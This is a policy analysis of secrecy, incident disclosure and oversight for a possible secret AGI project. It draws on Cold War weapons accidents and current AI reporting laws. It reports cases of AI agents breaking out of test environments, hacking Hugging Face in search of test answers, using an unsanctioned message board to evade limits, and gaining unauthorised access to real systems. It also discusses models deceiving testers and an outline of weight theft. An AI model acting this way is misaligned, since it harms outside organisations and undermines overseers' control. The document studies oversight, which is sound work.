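Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. They also think Aschenbrenner has not explained how Washington could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without provoking a Chinese attack. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safer.

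They also question whether the two countries are racing, since neither has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply, objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely.

Fear of a rival can make even a very dangerous project look reasonable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead.

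In a secret project, the same small group could make both estimates. If the real chance of losing control were 25 percent, going ahead would be a mistake even by the group's own reasoning, but few outsiders could point this out. Outsiders also could not check the group's intelligence about China. Scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when much of the American evidence on Sverdlovsk was classified.

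Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. Suppose the United States thinks there is a chance $p$ that China will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

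which is true whenever $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, inspections would not need to be perfect, but secrecy could still push each side's confidence below the threshold.

The result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2 points. A government that expected to win safely, and valued victory at more than 10 points, would race even if it were certain China was holding back. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about an American victory than Katzke and Futerman, so he would probably reject their numbers.

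### How much to keep secret

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both want to keep the weights secret. Kokotajlo would let the public know what the latest models can do and let scientists study them, but he would not let terrorists obtain the weights. The two disagree mainly about how many people should see the rest of the work.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would speed up the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race as fast as they could anyway. He also expects China to learn most of what matters by spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

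The Cold War accidents only partly support this argument. The CIA had only vague and often mistaken reports about Kyshtym, and there is no sign that Soviet spies knew about the Green Run. A rival may put more effort into stealing useful designs than into finding out about accidents.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The plan would also force AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of the plan's supplements, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares four arrangements and estimates how much of the developers' algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

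| Arrangement | What could leave the research data centres | Algorithms leaked | How well the public could judge safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | About 67% | Very well |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, researchers, and weights for public services | About 47% | Depends on what officials remove |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights for public services | About 14% | Not at all |
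| Shutdown | No large-scale research to protect | No new ones | No new systems to judge |

The planners say that they are not security experts and that these figures are very rough. If the figures are about right, moderate secrecy achieves little. Filtering the reports but letting researchers go home would reduce the leak by only 20 percentage points, because people can memorise algorithms. To stop most of the leak, the project would have to keep researchers and auditors on site and cut off their communications, which is stricter than Mayak, where employees were allowed to leave.

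The planners recommend total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They admit that transparency has drawbacks for safety as well as security, since companies might avoid research whose results could embarrass them. Hanford's records suggest that this is a real concern. Parker criticised the Green Run in an internal report, and he might have been less frank if he had expected the newspapers to print it.

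Their plan also depends on an agreement that opens Chinese research to inspection. If the United States published everything on its own, it would give up much of its lead and learn nothing about China's work. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger if the two countries cannot reach a deal. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal would be easier to adopt without a deal, because companies could publish test results and safety arguments without publishing every algorithm.

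### What outsiders could detect

Katzke and Futerman think it would be very hard to hide a project to build superintelligence. It would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity, specialised chips and many researchers, and foreign intelligence agencies could watch all of these. They add that hiding one would become easier if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects that a company could keep AGI secret if it achieved it in the next few years.

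They could both be right, because outsiders could detect a project without learning what its AI can do. Satellites can show a new data centre, and power use can suggest how hard its computers are working, but neither shows whether the AI has started to deceive its testers.

In this respect a data centre resembles Compound 19 more than Hanford, whose gases could reveal its work. A data centre can use the same chips to run a public chatbot or train a secret model, just as a microbiology institute can use the same buildings to work on vaccines or weapons.

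The table lists some events at an AGI project and what outsiders might see. The first row follows Katzke and Futerman, the row on theft follows *AI 2027*, and the other rows are inferences.

| Event | Likely trace outside the project |
|---|---|
| Workers build the data centres | Construction, power use and chip purchases |
| A new model reaches human level | Perhaps none |
| A model deceives its testers | None |
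| A spy copies the weights | A few minutes of unusual network traffic |
| A model breaks into another organisation's computers | Records and perhaps damage at that organisation |

In *AI 2027*, spies steal a file of about 3 terabytes by copying a different part of it from each of 25 servers. At nearly a gigabyte a second, each part takes about two minutes. The original file stays in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Missing plutonium could be noticed at Hanford, where an engineer told Dorn Steele that 40 kilograms had disappeared.

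The *AI 2040* planners would make theft slower by limiting all the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. Even if a thief could use the whole connection, the same file would take

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{6} \text{ bytes per second}} = 3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 35 \text{ days}$$

which would give the staff much longer to notice.

The event in the last row of the table has already happened. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to its test. If a model misbehaved without leaving its developer's computers, outsiders would have no such evidence.

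Years later, investigators could also have trouble working out what had happened. Medvedev could use measurements of strontium still in the soil a decade after the explosion, and Abramova preserved tissue from the victims at Sverdlovsk. After a failure in a data centre, the main evidence would be computer records, which the project would control and could delete.

But if those records survived, they could be much better than anything from the weapons plants. Researchers still have only a rough estimate of how much iodine the Green Run released. A data centre can record every instruction an AI receives and every answer it gives. An independent body that held copies could reconstruct a failure in far more detail, although it might still struggle to explain why the AI behaved as it did.

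### How far the comparison holds

Kokotajlo's essay, *The Manhattan Trap* and Aschenbrenner's two chapters all refer to the Manhattan Project, mostly to its spies and secrecy, but none of them mentions Hanford's releases, Kyshtym or Sverdlovsk. Any lesson from these accidents for a secret AGI project is therefore an inference from the history, and the comparison is weak in several places.

The first difference is that an AI project's own staff might not know that something had gone wrong. At Hanford and Mayak, and probably at Compound 19, people inside the program knew about the release within days. Kokotajlo warns that some misaligned systems would try to hide the fault from their developers. A rule requiring staff to report accidents would not help if the staff didn't know about the accident. Giving more outside researchers access to the system might help to find the fault, which strengthens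 the argument for openness.

An accident with a secret AGI could also do much wider harm. The authorities could move people away from the Kyshtym fallout, but an escaped AI could copy itself to computers in many countries, leaving no safe area to move people to. Rendall and colleagues warn that misaligned superintelligence could lead to human extinction, which would leave no one to benefit from an official admission decades later.

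Nobody could hide a disaster on that scale. Secrecy is more likely to conceal smaller failures, such as a model that deceives its testers but does no damage. Those failures would matter mainly as warnings to other developers.

The people running an AGI project would share the danger, as naval reactor crews do. That should make them more careful, but only if they recognise the danger. The iodine from the Green Run drifted towards Richland, where many of Hanford's own employees lived, and their children could also take it in through milk.

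An AGI project might also need fewer people. Mayak had many employees with families and friends, and rumours of the explosion soon reached foreigners. Kokotajlo expects AGI to do much of its developers' research, so a company could share its secrets with very few people, leaving fewer who could warn the public.

Today's AI companies are much more open than the weapons plants were. They sell their models to the public, let outside evaluators examine some of their work and employ people who can leave for a competitor. Hanford's neighbours had no comparable sources of information. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that researchers gossiped at parties. This openness makes it easier for China to steal an algorithm, but also harder for a company to hide an accident.

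Outsiders learn less from public products if a company keeps its best models to itself. The other differences could disappear if a government took over and adopted Aschenbrenner's security measures. The project would then be closer to Hanford or Mayak than to an AI company today.

A government could still admit outside evaluators with security clearances, as the Navy did when it showed its secret reactor designs to the AEC's safety experts. The evaluators could look for errors the staff had missed and report them to Congress. But they would face a more severe version of METR's problem, because they could not discuss what they had seen with most of the specialists who might understand it.

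## Which AI incidents must be disclosed, and where classified work is exempt

Legislators wrote the current laws on AI incidents with commercial products in mind. Companies have to report serious incidents to a government office but not to the public, and most of these duties do not apply to secret government work.

### Three reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places extra duties on those that earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

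The details for the two states come mainly from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the insurance publisher IRMI.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models; members of the public may also report | As in California | Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
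| What counts | Death or injury from losing control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
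| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered | Mostly not covered until they reach the market |

California's definition leaves out many serious events because it usually requires someone to get hurt. If a spy copied a model's weights, which is Aschenbrenner's main fear, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury, but the EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. A rule based on injury would also have excused Hanford from reporting the Green Run, since nobody could show that it had hurt anyone.

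Deception is the only kind of incident that a California developer must report even if nobody is harmed. The developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

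The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is hard to classify under that rule. Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British minister for AI that several OpenAI agents had got past their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode revealed about the risk of catastrophe. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents in Britain and whether they were adequate.

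The deadlines also depend on someone noticing the incident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, they found that batch, which contained a fourth case, dating from January. A 15-day deadline would have had no effect during the seven months before they found it.

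### Who sees the reports

A California incident report needs only four items, according to the legal database Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. Someone harmed by a model might therefore never see the report on that incident.

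Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send California a summary, normally every three months, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. This part of the law is the most relevant to a company hiding AGI, because it applies even without a public release or an accident. However, the summaries are confidential, and the company writes them itself.

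In New York, the attorney general can take a company to court for failing to report, but the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

### Federal and military projects

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If someone later puts such a system to civilian use, the act applies to that use. The act also exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so even a civilian project could remain exempt as long as its developer kept the model in the laboratory.

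SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon hired a company to build AGI under a contract that forbade it to describe incidents to outsiders, the company would have to follow the contract.

The Constitution would limit California even without these exceptions, as a case about Hanford shows. In 2018, Washington State passed a law that made it easier for people working at Hanford under federal contracts to get workers' compensation. The law raised the federal government's costs, and the government sued. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law.

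The Court applied an old rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or treat the government or its contractors worse than others, unless Congress clearly consents. Congress had let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land, but the Court found that it had not clearly permitted a law that singled out federal work. Washington State had already replaced the 2018 law with one that was not limited to federal sites.

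California's law covers every developer above the same thresholds and does not single out federal contractors, so the 2022 ruling would not exempt a company merely because it worked for the government. The state would have a much weaker position if the government ran the project itself, because California cannot order a federal agency to file reports. Hiring a company to run the site would not necessarily change this. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Court wrote that a federally owned facility keeps its protection from direct state regulation when a private contractor operates it, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Contractors have always run the federally owned Hanford site, and an AI company could run a federal data centre under the same arrangement.

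Even a company working on its own premises could not send classified details to California, because federal law restricts who may receive them and overrides state law where the two conflict. The state might get an unclassified outline at most.

Congress does not face these limits and could require a federal AGI project to report incidents to an independent office whose staff hold security clearances. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law lets the state approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Such approval would help companies avoid reporting twice, but it would not add any reporting of classified work unless the federal standard covered that work.

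### What staff with clearances can report

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and a California Legislature analysis lists this among the bill's main purposes. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. It does not entitle them to give classified information to state officials.

Someone in a classified program has to report through federal channels, which depend on the employer. Most civil servants can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and the law protects them from retaliation. Employees of defence contractors have similar protection. Neither group is protected if they give classified information to a newspaper.

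Under a separate procedure set by a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. A complaint made on the day of the Sverdlovsk leak could have taken until 23 April to reach legislators, by which time at least 45 people had died.

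The procedure can also fail. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers said it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress got it only after the dispute became public. A warning about AI could be held back in a similar way, because the definition excludes differences of opinion about policy. An engineer who thought a model was deceiving its testers might have only ambiguous evidence, and managers could call the complaint a disagreement about how much risk to accept.

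### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

Some companies let outsiders see more than the law requires. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example so far. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

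According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, METR's study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

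Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers move faster.

The redactions matter because the published evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated pace of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR saw evidence that might help narrow this range, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

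Anthropic let METR disagree with it in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Members of Parliament have had less success than METR. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, refusing because the material was commercially sensitive but accepting that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

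### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

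Evaluators who work inside a company can find weaknesses before these cause an incident. In a separate exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account on 22 October.

The White House has also asked companies to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. None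 of these deadlines concerns telling the public about an incident.

### The July 2026 test incident

The best recent example of prompt disclosure comes from a government. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The date comes from AISI and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

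| Date in 2026 | Days after detection | What AISI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 0 | Detected the activity and stopped the tests within about an hour |
| 4 August | 7 | Published a summary and a technical report |
| 1 October | 65 | Described changes to the security of its tests |
| 23 October | 87 | Published an investigation of the models' behaviour |

In its *Incident Report*, AISI said that agents had gone beyond their instructions in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting harm. Before publishing, it contacted affected parties and worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to notify the users whom Mythos 5 had approached.

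AISI also published its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Its staff had also set up some tasks incorrectly. Nobody had built a system to watch the tests as they ran, and general security monitoring eventually caught the activity instead. AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

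The October publications dealt with why the models had behaved as they did. AISI (2026) published its findings on the same day as Anthropic's separate analysis, so readers could compare the two. The full paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reported that in simulations of the test, Mythos 5 often decided without good reason that its targets were not real. The paper reported similar results for other companies' models.

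Probably none of the three laws required any of this. AISI is not a developer, nobody was hurt, and the agents had mainly tried to deceive outsiders rather than the companies that made them. AISI still went public in about half the time that California gives a company to file a confidential report.

AISI had less reason to hide the incident than a weapons plant would. It tests models but does not build them, so it had no production target to protect, and its job is to find dangerous behaviour. The attempt had also left traces on a public website, where a software maintainer had already spotted the malicious code. AISI deserves credit for publishing its own errors, but we cannot tell from this case how quickly it would have reported a failure that only its staff could see.

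AISI also depends on companies for access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. The decision may have been unrelated to the August report, but a company that can refuse a test can also prevent any disclosures the test might have led to.

### What could survive classification

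If the United States classified an AGI project, the state and European reporting duties would mostly no longer apply. Evaluators could keep working on it if they obtained clearances, but they might lose the right to tell the public that someone had cut their report, since even the existence of a finding could be classified. In the early 1980s, however, GAO criticised safety oversight at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants in a public report without revealing how to make a bomb. Evaluators could publish their conclusions about an AGI project in the same way if Congress gave them that right in advance.

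The government could easily keep auditors under the White House accord by writing audits into its contracts. However, the auditors' reports would go to the company and the agency that wanted the project to succeed, which would bring back the problem of self-regulation.

Congressional oversight would probably survive classification best. Congress's committees already handle classified information, and a law could entitle them to the kind of evidence that Anthropic has so far refused to give Byrne. Legislators might then learn more about a secret federal project than they now learn about a private company. But congressional oversight did not prevent the Green Run at Hanford, so a committee would need to have its own technical staff and to receive incident reports within days.

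Congress could also require the project to warn people affected by an incident. AISI's staff worked with GitHub to notify the users involved without publishing how Mythos 5 works. A secret project could likewise tell a hospital that someone had broken into its computers and which records to check, without revealing that the intruder was an AI.
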